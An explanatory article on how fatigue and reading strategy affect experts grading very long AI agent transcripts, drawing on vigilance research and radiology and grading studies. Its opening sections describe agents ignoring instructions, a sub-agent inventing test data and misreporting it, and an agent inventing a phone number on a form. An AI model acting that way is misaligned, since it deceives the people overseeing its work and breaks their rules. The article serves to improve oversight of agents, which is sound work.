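# Reviewer fatigue and reading strategies for very long AI agent transcripts

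## What a reviewer of a long agent run has to read

An AI agent is a language model inside a program, called a scaffold, that lets it act. The scaffold gives the model tools such as a command line, a web browser or a file editor, returns the result of each action to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task ends or the budget runs out. A run is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final output, and a transcript is the ordered record of a run. Research agents read literature, design experiments and write papers, and their runs can last for days. When the research question is open, the person grading the work is usually an expert, who has to review a transcript far longer than anything people normally read. Reviewer fatigue is the loss of care and accuracy that can come with so much reading. Reading strategies are how a reviewer chooses what to read, in what order and with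 what help.

### Inside a transcript

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of a log into four categories: model inputs (instructions, prompts); model outputs (messages, reasoning, tool calls); environment responses (tool results, error messages); and metadata, such as timestamps and token counts. A token is the unit in which language models read and write text, about three quarters of an English word in ordinary prose.

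Here are a few entries from an invented transcript. The agent has to find out whether a filter that removes doubtful training examples makes a text classifier more accurate.

| Entry | Kind of record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | Test the filter on two datasets. Repeat each test at least five times. Write a paper of at most nine pages. |
| 212 | Reasoning | Two repeats on the first dataset show no gain. A third would take forty minutes. Two are probably enough. |
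| 213 | Tool call | Run the evaluation script on the test file. |
| 214 | Tool result | 1,900 lines of output. Line 1,204 is a warning that the script skipped 31% of the test rows. |
| 215 | Delegation | A sub-agent is to test the filter on the second dataset. |
| 216 | Sub-agent's report | No gain on the second dataset. |
| 217 | Compaction | Summary of the work so far: the filter brings no gain on either dataset. Next step: write the paper. |

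The paper from this run will state that the filter brings no gain on two datasets. But at entry 212 the agent chose to run two repeats instead of the five it was instructed to run, and after entry 214 it continued with a third of the test data missing. Consequential decisions like these change what a run finds or what its findings mean. Most of the other entries would be routine steps, such as opening a file, correcting a path, or waiting for a job to finish. The layout doesn't distinguish consequential decisions from routine steps, and a decision to ignore a warning has no entry of its own.

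At entry 215, the main agent, or orchestrator, hands part of the work to a sub-agent, which keeps its own record and sends back a report. Suppose the sub-agent's record shows that it failed to download the second dataset and tested the filter on fifty rows it had written itself. The orchestrator's record contains only the report, which may not mention this. Sub-agents can also work in parallel, in which case there is no single order in which to read the run, and they can produce most of the text. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which 79 sub-agent deployments produced 89% of almost 13 million tokens.

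Entry 217 is a context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long run the scaffold replaces earlier parts of the agent's working context with a shorter summary. The summary in the excerpt omits the rule about five repeats, so the agent works without that rule from then on, even though the reviewer can still see it in the full log. To grade a later decision fairly, the reviewer has to know whether the agent still had the rule in its context, because ignoring a rule is a different mistake from acting without it. That means finding the last compaction before the decision and reading what was left in the context.

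An agent's instructions come partly from the task, partly from the scaffold and partly from the model provider. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that reconstructing exactly what an agent saw can take real work.

### Grading the paper and grading the decisions

A reviewer can grade the final paper as a conference referee would, by checking whether its claims follow from its evidence. The reviewer can instead grade the decisions behind the paper, such as whether the agent chose sensible data, gave up an idea for good reasons and stopped at the right moment. Those decisions cannot be judged from the paper alone, because different runs can produce the same text. An agent that ran one test and an agent that ran twenty and reported only the best may submit identical papers, but the second agent's result deserves much less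 trust.

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build an iPhone app and take it through Apple's review. Apple approved the app, which counted as success. Nobody noticed until they read the logs afterwards that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form, although earlier in the same run it had asked for help when it could not find its credentials.

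Reading the record can also show that a grade on the outcome was wrong. In their log-analysis paper, Kirgis and colleagues examined runs by 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which the agent works an airline's service desk. They found errors or ambiguities in the test materials for 25 of the 50 tasks, and the scores had counted these faults against the agents. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that a model solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of that rise comes from the search method, since they started with tasks that almost every agent had failed.

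The same paper argues that an evaluation exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that a lucky shortcut is little help in predicting that. This is its answer to the objection that results are what matter and evaluators should not prescribe how an agent reaches them. The objection seems even weaker for research, because a finding is only as good as the procedure behind it, and readers of a paper written by humans already rely on trust in the authors for the parts of the procedure they cannot see.

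### The shadow evaluations

The fullest example of both kinds of grading so far is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had an agent work on the central question of each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, while neither paper was public. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent "shadows" the original study. The agent cannot look up the answer, and its graders have spent months on the same problem.

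One question, which the study labels Personas, was whether researchers can break down, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. For the other, TabPFN, agents had to build a detector that raises an alarm when a certain type of model for tabular data becomes materially less accurate after deployment. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped to set the budgets. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw scaffold and had six days of clock time (120 hours, which the researchers extended by 24), $3,000 of model credits, rented processors for experiments and access to the open web.

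The authors graded the resulting papers on a conference review form, which scores four criteria from 1 to 4 and the paper overall from 1 to 6. The Personas paper received an overall score of 2 (reject) and the TabPFN paper a 1 (strong reject). They rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. Their judgement was not blind, because they knew that an agent had written the papers and each had already answered the question in a different way. However, the scores were low enough that some bias would not have changed the outcome.

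The review form covers the paper, but reviewers had questions that the paper didn't answer. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, could not tell which of two detectors had produced one of its tables, because the main text and an appendix described different procedures. He also asked why the agent had rebuilt a competing method when the original code was public. Conference reviewers would put such questions to the authors, but here the natural place to look for answers is the transcript.

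A separate analysis of the logs traced how the runs developed. The Personas agent had planned roughly two days of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered and dropped six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then never changed its approach again. The analysts also found five occasions when sub-agents invented or misreported results. The orchestrator, which had been told to check their work, caught all five, though the analysts may have missed others. As the runs went on, the agents increasingly ignored explicit rules about exploration time and paper length, partly because of compaction, according to the study. A software fault also forced 14 session resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agents lost context they had built up each time.

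Peter Kirgis and Andrew Schwartz, who had built the agents, led this analysis. Seven others contributed, and the team discloses that it used AI to help read the logs and checked the output. To look for cheating, the team reviewed the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed. The paper doesn't report how long the analysis took, but an accompanying essay by Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reports that the team spent over a hundred hours in total. Neither text breaks that total down by run or reader, or gives the share of the logs that a person read directly. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have more readily noticed failures that fit their expectations. Their co-authors disagreed about whether the agents in these runs lacked creativity or had stuck to early conclusions.

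The study graded only two papers in depth because such grading requires experts on the question to spend "days on the review". That estimate is for finished papers of about ten pages. To grade every consequential decision, reviewers would also have to read the record of the run.

### How long the reading takes

A rough calculation needs two assumptions: 0.75 words per token, and a reading speed of 238 words a minute, an ordinary pace for an adult reading English prose silently. Reading time in hours is then

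tokens × 0.75 ÷ (238 × 60),

or one hour for about every 19,000 tokens.

| Tokens | Words | Hours of reading | At 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 225,000 | 16 | 2 days |
| 1.4 million | 1.1 million | 75 | 2 weeks |
| 13 million | 9.8 million | 680 | 17 weeks |
| 100 million | 75 million | 5,250 | 2½ years |

The 13 million figure is the token count of the run in *Transect*, and 1.4 million is about the orchestrator's share. That run was on the TabPFN question, but it may not be one of the two that the authors graded, because Pilditch and colleagues name an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. It still indicates the scale. The last row is realistic too, since Kapoor and colleagues put the transcripts of long tasks at up to hundreds of millions of tokens.

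At 19,000 tokens an hour, the team could cover 1.9 million tokens in its hundred hours of work if it read without a break, about 15% of one such run. If the graded runs were of similar size, the analysts cannot have read them in full. They must have read selectively and relied on their AI tools.

These figures are probably far too high for a transcript made mostly of training progress lines, and probably too low for one dense with code and argument. Code, file paths and numbers break into more tokens per word than prose does, so the true word count is lower than the table shows. Much tool output is also repetitive, as when an agent prints the same file again after a small edit or a training job writes thousands of nearly identical progress lines, and a reader can skip over these in seconds. But nobody can understand unfamiliar code at 238 words a minute, and checking a table of forty results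 against the claim it supports may take several minutes. The calculation also leaves out the time reviewers spend going back to earlier passages, opening the files and papers that the agent used, and thinking about what a competent researcher would have done.

### Four ways to miss a bad decision

A reviewer can miss a flawed decision by never reading the passage that contains it. In the invented excerpt, the warning about skipped rows is on line 1,204 of a tool result, where a reviewer could easily scroll past it. Reviewers normally leave passages unread in transcripts as long as those in the table, so the useful measure is coverage, which is the share of the transcript, or of its consequential decisions, that the reviewer has read in the original.

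A reviewer can also read the relevant passage and miss the problem, as when a warning on line 1,204 looks like the hundreds of harmless lines around it. Reading for more hours leaves less of the transcript unread, but it may also cause the reviewer to overlook warnings.

Some problems are visible only when a reviewer compares distant passages. In entry 212, the agent settles for two repeats because they agree and a third is slow, which seems reasonable unless the reviewer remembers that entry 1 required five. Pilditch and colleagues list the ability to connect distant events among the scarce skills that transcript review requires. Selective reading makes this harder. Dubois and colleagues suggest that reading about five turns on either side of a key moment can be more helpful than reading a whole transcript, but a reviewer who did that at entry 212 would not see the rule in entry 1.

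Finally, an attentive reviewer can still be misled if the text they are reading describes the work incorrectly. The sub-agent's report at entry 216 contains such an error, the compaction summary at entry 217 repeats it, and a summary that a language model writes for the reviewer could repeat it again. Reading any of these more closely would not reveal the fifty invented rows. The reviewer has to open the sub-agent's own record to find them, and nothing in the report gives a reason to do so.

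## How attention declines during long searches

After several hours of reading, a reviewer may scroll past a warning they would have noticed in the first ten minutes. Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for the decline in people's ability to detect rare targets as a monitoring task goes on. They have studied it since the Second World War, mostly in people watching a display for a rare signal. Nobody appears to have measured it in people reading agent transcripts, so applying the laboratory findings to them is an inference.

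### The clock test

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer their watch went on, even though they were trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, and he published his experiments in 1948.

Mackworth replaced the radar with a simpler display. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a blank white surface, one step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 per half-hour, so roughly one movement in 100 or 150 was a skip.

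*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written with tank crews in mind, describes participants who watched for signals for one or two hours. Detections fell by about 10 percent after the first thirty minutes, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Shalev calls the drop drastic, which seems strong for a loss of that size. Participants who took a half-hour break after the first half-hour recovered completely. Those who also had to listen for a telephone message did worse overall, but improved sharply when a call after an hour encouraged them to try harder. Telling participants in advance to expect more signals at a certain point made no difference.

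In later experiments the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Teichner's *Predicting Human Performance III*, a technical report on simple visual signals, describes the loss as "small in amount". These are group averages. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) notes that individuals rarely follow the smooth average curve and that some studies find no decline at all.

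### What makes the decline larger

In this literature, an event is anything the observer has to check, such as one step of the pointer. When events come faster, people detect fewer targets and their performance usually falls more steeply over time, even if the proportion of targets stays the same. People also miss more targets when the targets are faint or brief, or when their timing or location is uncertain. If targets can appear in several places, people concentrate on the places where they expect them.

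In 1979 Parasuraman argued that people become worse at telling targets from other events only when the events come quickly and the task puts a load on memory. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes one of his experiments, which compared two listening tasks. In one, participants heard a series of tones and had to notice a slightly louder one, which meant remembering the normal loudness. In the other, they heard bursts of noise and had to notice a tone inside one of them, which didn't require remembering earlier sounds. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute. Participants reported fewer targets over time in all four combinations of task and rate, but they became worse at telling targets from other sounds only when they had to remember the loudness and the tones came at the faster rate.

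A meta-analysis by See and colleagues in 1995 found that the problem was more widespread. It covered 138 conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, and measured how far the ability to distinguish targets fell between the first and last periods of a watch. The average fall was 0.71, in units of the random variation in the scores. Transcripts consist of words and numbers, so the most relevant conditions are those with symbolic material, such as watching a stream of blurred digits for a zero:

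| Symbolic material | Slow events | Fast events |
|---|---|---|
| Everything needed is in view | 0.00 (1 condition) | 0.47 (30 conditions) |
| Comparison with something remembered | 0.78 (3 conditions) | 0.76 (5 conditions) |

The declines are larger in the memory tasks, but those two figures are based on only eight conditions. The figure that best matches a reviewer who reads slowly and has to remember earlier instructions is based on three conditions.

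Making a task more complicated has had different effects in different experiments. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes one in which people watched three displays at once and their performance declined from the first signal. In others, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, but they missed many signals throughout. A reviewer whose performance is steady all day may therefore be missing a lot.

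### Worse at noticing, or less willing to report

A reviewer who reports fewer flaws late in the day may have become worse at recognising them, or may want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities, and *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains the theory for vigilance research.

Suppose that every decision in a transcript gives the reviewer some impression of how likely it is to be wrong. Flawed decisions give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, because some flawed decisions look fine and some sound ones look odd. The reviewer reports a decision when the impression passes a threshold. Reporting a flawed decision is a hit, and reporting a sound one is a false alarm. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that flawed and sound decisions give. The criterion, c, is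 the position of the threshold. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. When c is zero, the threshold lies halfway between the two averages. A higher c means the reviewer wants more evidence and makes fewer reports.

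Here is an invented review in which each half of the transcript contains 20 flawed and 100 sound decisions:

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed decisions reported | 16 of 20 (80%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Sound decisions reported | 10 of 100 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.03 |
| c | 0.22 | 0.63 |

The reviewer misses three more flaws in the second half, but is almost as good as before at telling flawed decisions from sound ones. What has mostly changed is the willingness to report a problem. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 10%, d′ would have fallen to 1.67, a much larger loss of sensitivity. (With only 20 flawed decisions in each half, a difference of three could also be chance.)

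The best remedy depends on why reviewers miss flaws. A reviewer who has adopted a stricter criterion for flagging problems may still have doubts about the decisions they let pass, and a form with a confidence rating for every decision might reveal those doubts. The ratings won't help if the reviewer can no longer tell flawed decisions from sound ones.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which of these changes causes the vigilance decrement. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found that the criterion became stricter, while another pair of researchers found that sensitivity fell. John Swets reviewed the evidence in 1977 and concluded that the criterion consistently became stricter. Sensitivity usually held steady, and where it fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. Later, See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell across a wide range of tasks.

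Thomson, Besner and Smilek objected in 2016 that many apparent falls in sensitivity could be artefacts. Most people in vigilance experiments make hardly any false alarms, so a further drop is hard to see. Suppose that hits fall from 80% to 65% and false alarms from 1% to 0.3%. Nearly all of that change comes from a stricter criterion, but a researcher with 100 non-target items would probably miss the fall in false alarms and conclude that sensitivity had dropped. Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a series of words for four-legged animals, and for one group they added animals without four legs as lures to produce more false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets and the lures, they found that the criterion had become stricter and sensitivity had not fallen.

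Critics replied that this argument ignores much of the earlier research, and Klein and Feltmate agree. They also discuss lapses, when the observer stops paying attention altogether. Lapses reduce both hits and false alarms, so they can be mistaken for a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. A 2021 experiment that varied the strength of the signal found evidence for a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and lapses. Later studies using the same approach confirmed the stricter criterion and the lapses, but not the loss of sensitivity. A recent conference poster, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), also found a change in criterion rather than sensitivity in one continuous task. The evidence is therefore strongest for a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate still think real losses of sensitivity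 should not be ruled out, and these seem most plausible in tasks that rely on memory.

### Why performance falls

One explanation is that monitoring uses up a limited mental resource faster than people can restore it. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed the evidence for this view. People rate the workload of vigilance tasks as high, and they finish less engaged and more distressed, especially when the task is difficult. Blood flow to the brain, measured by ultrasound, also changes as performance declines. Grier and colleagues (2003) likewise use the workload ratings to argue against the older idea that people do badly because the task requires too little effort.

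The effect of Mackworth's telephone call is hard to explain by depletion, because it isn't clear how a few words of encouragement could have restored an exhausted resource. Hemmerich and colleagues add that many versions of the theory leave the "resource" abstract, which makes them hard to test.

According to the underload account, monotonous work bores people until their attention drifts to their own thoughts. Participants report more of these thoughts as a session goes on. Their performance often improves when the task becomes more varied or engaging, and in some experiments people did worse on an easy task than on two tasks at once. But other experiments found steeper declines in harder tasks, which boredom does not explain. The high workload ratings seem to be weaker evidence against this account, since keeping your mind on something dull can itself be hard work. One study found a decline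 at low and high demand but none in between. That would reconcile the two accounts, but the result has not always replicated.

According to the opportunity-cost model, attention declines because people weigh, largely without noticing, the value of continuing against the value of other things they could be doing, and put less effort into the task as the alternatives become more attractive. This fits the effect of the telephone call. Rewards during a watch also improve performance, but only briefly, and the radar operators missed submarines despite the stakes. A defender of the model could answer that any single minute of watching was still very unlikely to reveal a submarine. That answer is reasonable, but it also shows how easily the model can be made to fit results that seem to contradict it.

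Klein and Feltmate expect that no single theory will explain every case. Depletion would harm a reviewer's attention most after long stretches of difficult code or argument, while boredom would harm it most during thousands of routine log lines. Opportunity cost would matter most to an expert who has their own research to do.

### When flaws are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they are not tired. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. The prevalence of such rows ranged from 2% to 36%. When prevalence was higher, participants made more hits and more false alarms. They became stricter about reporting targets over time, particularly when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not fall. According to Skinner and Giesbrecht, researchers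 in several fields, including Wolfe and colleagues, have since used prevalence, instructions or rewards to shift people's criteria for reporting a target.

When flaws are rare, it can be reasonable for reviewers to require stronger evidence before reporting one. A reviewer who reports 80% of flawed decisions and 10% of sound ones will make 160 correct reports and 80 false ones in 1,000 decisions if 200 are flawed. If only 10 are flawed, the same reviewer will make 8 correct reports and 99 false ones. Reviewers who learn that more than 90% of their reports are false will probably report fewer decisions, and will then miss more of the few real flaws. Reviewers may therefore become stricter as agents improve, although no one seems to have tested this on transcripts.

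Unlike fatigue, the prevalence effect can appear in a rested reviewer, and a break doesn't remove it because flaws are just as rare afterwards. The two are easy to confuse because observers may overestimate how often targets occur at first, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that found strong support for such learning as a major cause of the stricter criterion. A reviewer who objects less often after the first hour may therefore have learned that the agent is fairly competent.

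Expectations can also carry over from earlier work. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports several studies in which people who had trained with frequent signals later did better than others, even when signals became rare. Reviewers who have practised on transcripts with many flaws may benefit in the same way.

### From the clock to the transcript

Reading a transcript is only partly like a laboratory vigilance task. The last column below gives the expected effect of each difference on the vigilance decrement.

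| Feature | Laboratory watch | Transcript reading | Expected decrement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Set by the apparatus | Set by the reader | Smaller |
| Time available to see a target | Often a second or less | Unlimited, with rereading | Smaller |
| Material | The same event repeated | Varied, with long repetitive stretches | Smaller, except in the repetitive stretches |
| Target | Defined in advance | A matter of judgement | Larger, mainly through a stricter criterion |
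| Memory | At most a simple standard | Instructions and results from far back | Larger |
| Place | Usually known | Anywhere in the record | Larger |
| Duration | Minutes to a few hours | Possibly days | Unknown |

Readers set their own pace, which is probably the best reason to expect a smaller decline in attention. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment in which people did better on a vigilance task when they could control its speed. In a 1971 review of the field, Broadbent concluded that detection does not decline at all when signals stay in view.

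Text that stays on the page helps only a reader who looks at it again, so a reviewer who reads transcripts all day may still miss more as time goes on. A reviewer who has scrolled past the warning about skipped rows in the invented transcript can go back at any time, but has no reason to. Control over pace also lets a tired reviewer speed up. Someone who scrolls through a log at five lines a second is checking 300 events a minute, ten times the faster rate in Parasuraman's listening experiment, and is working for that stretch under the conditions of a demanding laboratory watch.

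Expert reviewers may also find the work more interesting than watching a pointer. The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the decline in attention comes largely from making people keep watch in artificial conditions. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that it also appears in realistic studies of automated driving and military surveillance, so interest in the task may not prevent it.

The criterion matters more when reviewing requires judgement. Whether the pointer skipped a step is a matter of fact, but reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether an agent should have dropped an idea after one weak result. With more borderline cases, a small rise in the amount of evidence a reviewer wants could change many grades. The decline is also harder to measure, because hits and false alarms can't be counted until someone has established which decisions are flawed. One way round this is to plant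 decisions whose quality is known in advance.

The prediction about memory is uncertain because Parasuraman's experiment differs from transcript review. Its participants had to remember a loudness that they heard every few seconds, whereas a reviewer may have read an instruction, such as the rule about five repeats, two days before it matters, and could forget it even when rested. Experiments that added to people's memory load during a watch have also had mixed results, and reviewers can take notes. Reviewers will probably miss many problems that require connecting distant passages, but it is less clear that they will miss more of them with each hour of reading.

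In laboratory studies, most of the decline occurs in the first half-hour, and a break can reverse it. If transcript reading follows the same pattern, a reviewer facing 75 hours of reading would lose some accuracy early in each sitting and regain it after a rest, so the length of each sitting would matter more than the total reading time. The laboratory results are least informative about duration, because a two-hour laboratory session cannot show whether rest still restores performance on the fourth day.

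## Fatigue and order effects among expert readers and graders

Radiologists, teachers and judges also work through long series of cases, and researchers have used their records to study how their decisions change over time. The results are mixed. Radiologists were slightly worse at finding fractures after a day's work, but mammogram screeners raised fewer false alarms as a session went on and found about as many cancers. University graders gave lower marks to the work they graded last. Applying these results to transcripts is an inference, as it is with the laboratory studies.

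### Fractures at the end of the day

In *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2010), 20 radiologists and 20 residents (doctors training in radiology) examined 60 sets of bone X-rays, half of which showed a fracture. Each reader examined all 60 once before any clinical work and once after a full day of it.

The study measured accuracy as the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. This is the chance that a reader finds a case with a fracture more suspicious than a case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. According to the review *Fatigue in radiology*, the average was 0.885 before work and 0.852 after. Krupinski told Diagnostic Imaging that the difference was small, "on the order of 4%". That fairly describes the drop in accuracy, but the chance of ranking such a pair wrongly rose by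 more than a quarter, from 11.5% to 14.8%.

Readers also reported more fatigue and eye strain after work, and their eyes focused less well. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, another review, adds that residents' detection of fractures fell more than that of experienced radiologists. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* describes eye tracking on some of the images, which showed that late in the day readers viewed images for longer and took longer to look directly at a fracture, whether or not they reported it.

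The same people read the same cases at both times, so a different mix of cases cannot explain the drop. But half the cases had a fracture, far more than a screening programme would see, and no patient depended on the answers. The study also didn't test whether the readers who felt most tired lost the most accuracy. A second experiment, in which 44 readers looked for nodules in chest scans, gave similar results. Some studies from the 1970s and 1980s found that radiologists detected fewer nodules at the end of the day, while others found no change.

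Records of routine work are mixed too. *Errors in Radiology* cites a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues of residents on 12-hour night shifts, in which 29% of errors came in the last two hours, compared with the 17% expected if errors were spread evenly. However, the residents were probably short of sleep as well as tired from reading, and they may have read more cases in some hours than in others. *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* found no significant link between the shift and the accuracy of radiographers' first opinions on images, even though the workload grew by almost half from each shift to the next. Different people presumably staffed each shift, so this comparison is weak evidence about how one person's accuracy changes over a long day.

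### A million mammograms

In England's breast screening programme, two experts separately examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. They work in batches of 30 to 50 women, usually without a break. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol for a trial in the programme, notes that both experts normally read a batch in the same order, so if their attention fades, it fades on the same women's mammograms.

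Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy at 46 screening centres by having the second expert read the batch in the opposite order. According to Health Imaging, 360 experts in all read 596,642 mammogram examinations with the order reversed and 597,505 with the usual order. Reversing the order made no difference to the number of cancers found. HealthManagement (2016) reports that the experts recalled 4.14% of women with the reversed order and 4.17% with the usual one, and disagreed about 3.43% and 3.48%, respectively.

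Reversing the order could only help if experts became less accurate within a batch, so the result is evidence that they did not. The median batch had 35 women and, at the average pace of 69 seconds each, would take about 40 minutes. In the laboratory, most of the decline has happened by then. One weakness is that second readers could sometimes see the first reader's verdict (2 Minute Medicine, *Changing order of mammogram readings not linked to improved cancer detection rate*). This may have hidden some of the benefit of a fresh second opinion.

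Many experts read several batches in a row. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the trial's records to track experts' decisions on up to 200 women after a break (at least 20 minutes without entering a decision). For most experts, this covered more than two hours. The researchers could also estimate how many cancers the experts had missed, because they had records of cancers found through symptoms within three years of screening.

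| Women examined since the last break | Recalled for more tests | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

The experts became faster and recalled fewer women, while the share of cancers they found did not change significantly. Their sensitivity (d′) was stable and their criterion (c) became stricter. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates would mean 28,400 unnecessary recalls.

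Detection may not have been stable, though. For every five extra women since the last break, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 women, this compounds to a fall of about 4%, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast their result with a study of 610,104 women in Norway's screening programme, where detected cancers fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases. The two estimated falls in detection are close, although only the Norwegian one was statistically significant.

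Case order is less likely to explain the pattern in the English records than in the Norwegian study. In the reversed batches, the two experts read the same women in opposite orders, yet both recalled fewer women and worked faster as they went on. The pattern also held among sessions of similar length, so it can't be explained by quick, lenient readers choosing longer sessions. The Norwegian study had neither check.

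### Why the mammogram readers held up

The fracture study and the mammogram studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Krupinski and colleagues compared the start and end of a working day, whereas the English analysis followed experts for a few hours after a break. A radiologist could be as accurate in the second hour as in the first and still be less accurate after eight.

Unlike most laboratory participants, the mammogram readers also controlled their own pace and breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who also controlled their own timing. The screeners' performance declined little at low and medium workloads, but it did decline when bags came at a high rate. A reviewer who sets their own pace but has to finish a two-million-token transcript by a tight deadline may be more like the screeners with high workloads.

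People may also behave differently when they know they are in an experiment and nobody will be hurt. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* re-examined several image-reading experiments in which lesions were much more common than in practice. In one of them, Krupinski's, the 30 easier cases came before the 30 harder ones, so accuracy would probably have fallen during the session even if nobody had tired. This does not affect the comparison between morning and evening.

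Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the stricter criterion did little harm because the experts had been recalling so many women. Fewer than 1% of the women had a cancer that screening found, so nearly all the borderline cases were healthy. The researchers add that experienced readers can sense within a quarter of a second whether an image is abnormal, which may protect them when they shorten their search. Transcript reviewers have no reason to expect the same protection, because a wrong choice of dataset doesn't look odd at a glance.

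Experts recalled 5% of women when they started after at least eight hours away and about 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more, but in both cases the rate then fell again. Breaks therefore partly restored their readiness to raise alarms, including false ones. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts read for as long as they choose with few interruptions, but warn against assuming this holds for other tasks.

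### Hours of video from one patient

Capsule endoscopy is a closer match for transcript review than mammography is, because the reader works through a very long record of a single case. A mammogram takes about a minute to read, and the next one is from a different patient. In capsule endoscopy, the patient swallows a small camera that films the gut as it passes through. *Training in Capsule Endoscopy* reports that the small bowel footage lasts 8 to 11 hours and that readers view it at 5 to 40 images a second, with up to four images on screen at once. According to *Capsule Endoscopy*, one examination can contain more than 50,000 images and usually takes between 30 minutes and two hours to read.

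A video of 50,000 images lasts about 83 minutes at 10 images a second and about 21 minutes at 40. At the faster speed, an abnormality that appears in only four images is on screen for a tenth of a second. Choosing a speed is therefore partly choosing what to risk missing, as it is for someone scrolling through a log. Software can also condense the video, but the summary may leave out something important. The comparison with logs is limited because bleeding can be visible in a single image, whereas the agent's decision to stop after two repeats is wrong only in light of an instruction from much earlier.

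Readers of capsule endoscopy videos often disagree with each other and with their own earlier readings. *Inter/Intra-Observer Agreement in Video-Capsule Endoscopy* gathered 579 comparisons from 60 studies. Agreement was good or perfect in 23% of comparisons between different readers and 36% of comparisons between two readings by the same person. Fatigue, difficult images and vague categories may all contribute to the disagreement, but these figures can't separate their effects. They do suggest that a second reading by the same person is a weak check on a long record.

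*Clinicians' Guide to Artificial Intelligence in Colon Capsule Endoscopy* warns that fatigue and the reader's ability to concentrate can affect the result. It recommends protected reading time, with at least 45 to 65 minutes on average for the first reader of a colon video and 25 to 35 minutes for the person who validates the reading. It also says that nobody has established the best way to read these videos.

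### Marking a pile of assignments

Radiologists look for something that is, at least in principle, either there or not. Grading an agent's decisions is often more like marking an essay, where the grader judges how good the work is. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, studied such judgements at a large American university using Canvas, an online coursework system. They analysed grading order in about 4.4 million human-graded submissions, in piles of 5 to 60 per grader, and allowed for differences between graders and for each student's earlier grades and background.

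The table shows how much lower the marks were than those of the first ten submissions in the pile, in standard deviations of marks on the same assignment.

| Position in the pile | All submissions | Roughly random order |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 21–30 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 31–40 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 41–50 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 51–60 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Comments on later work were also more negative and a little less polite, even when the mark was the same.

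Students who submit late may do worse and also be graded last, but the gap at the end of the pile was still 0.18 after Pei and colleagues removed the latest tenth of submissions. The "roughly random" column is weaker evidence than its name suggests, because it covers piles whose order had little relation to surnames, which would include those of a grader who put off the weakest essays.

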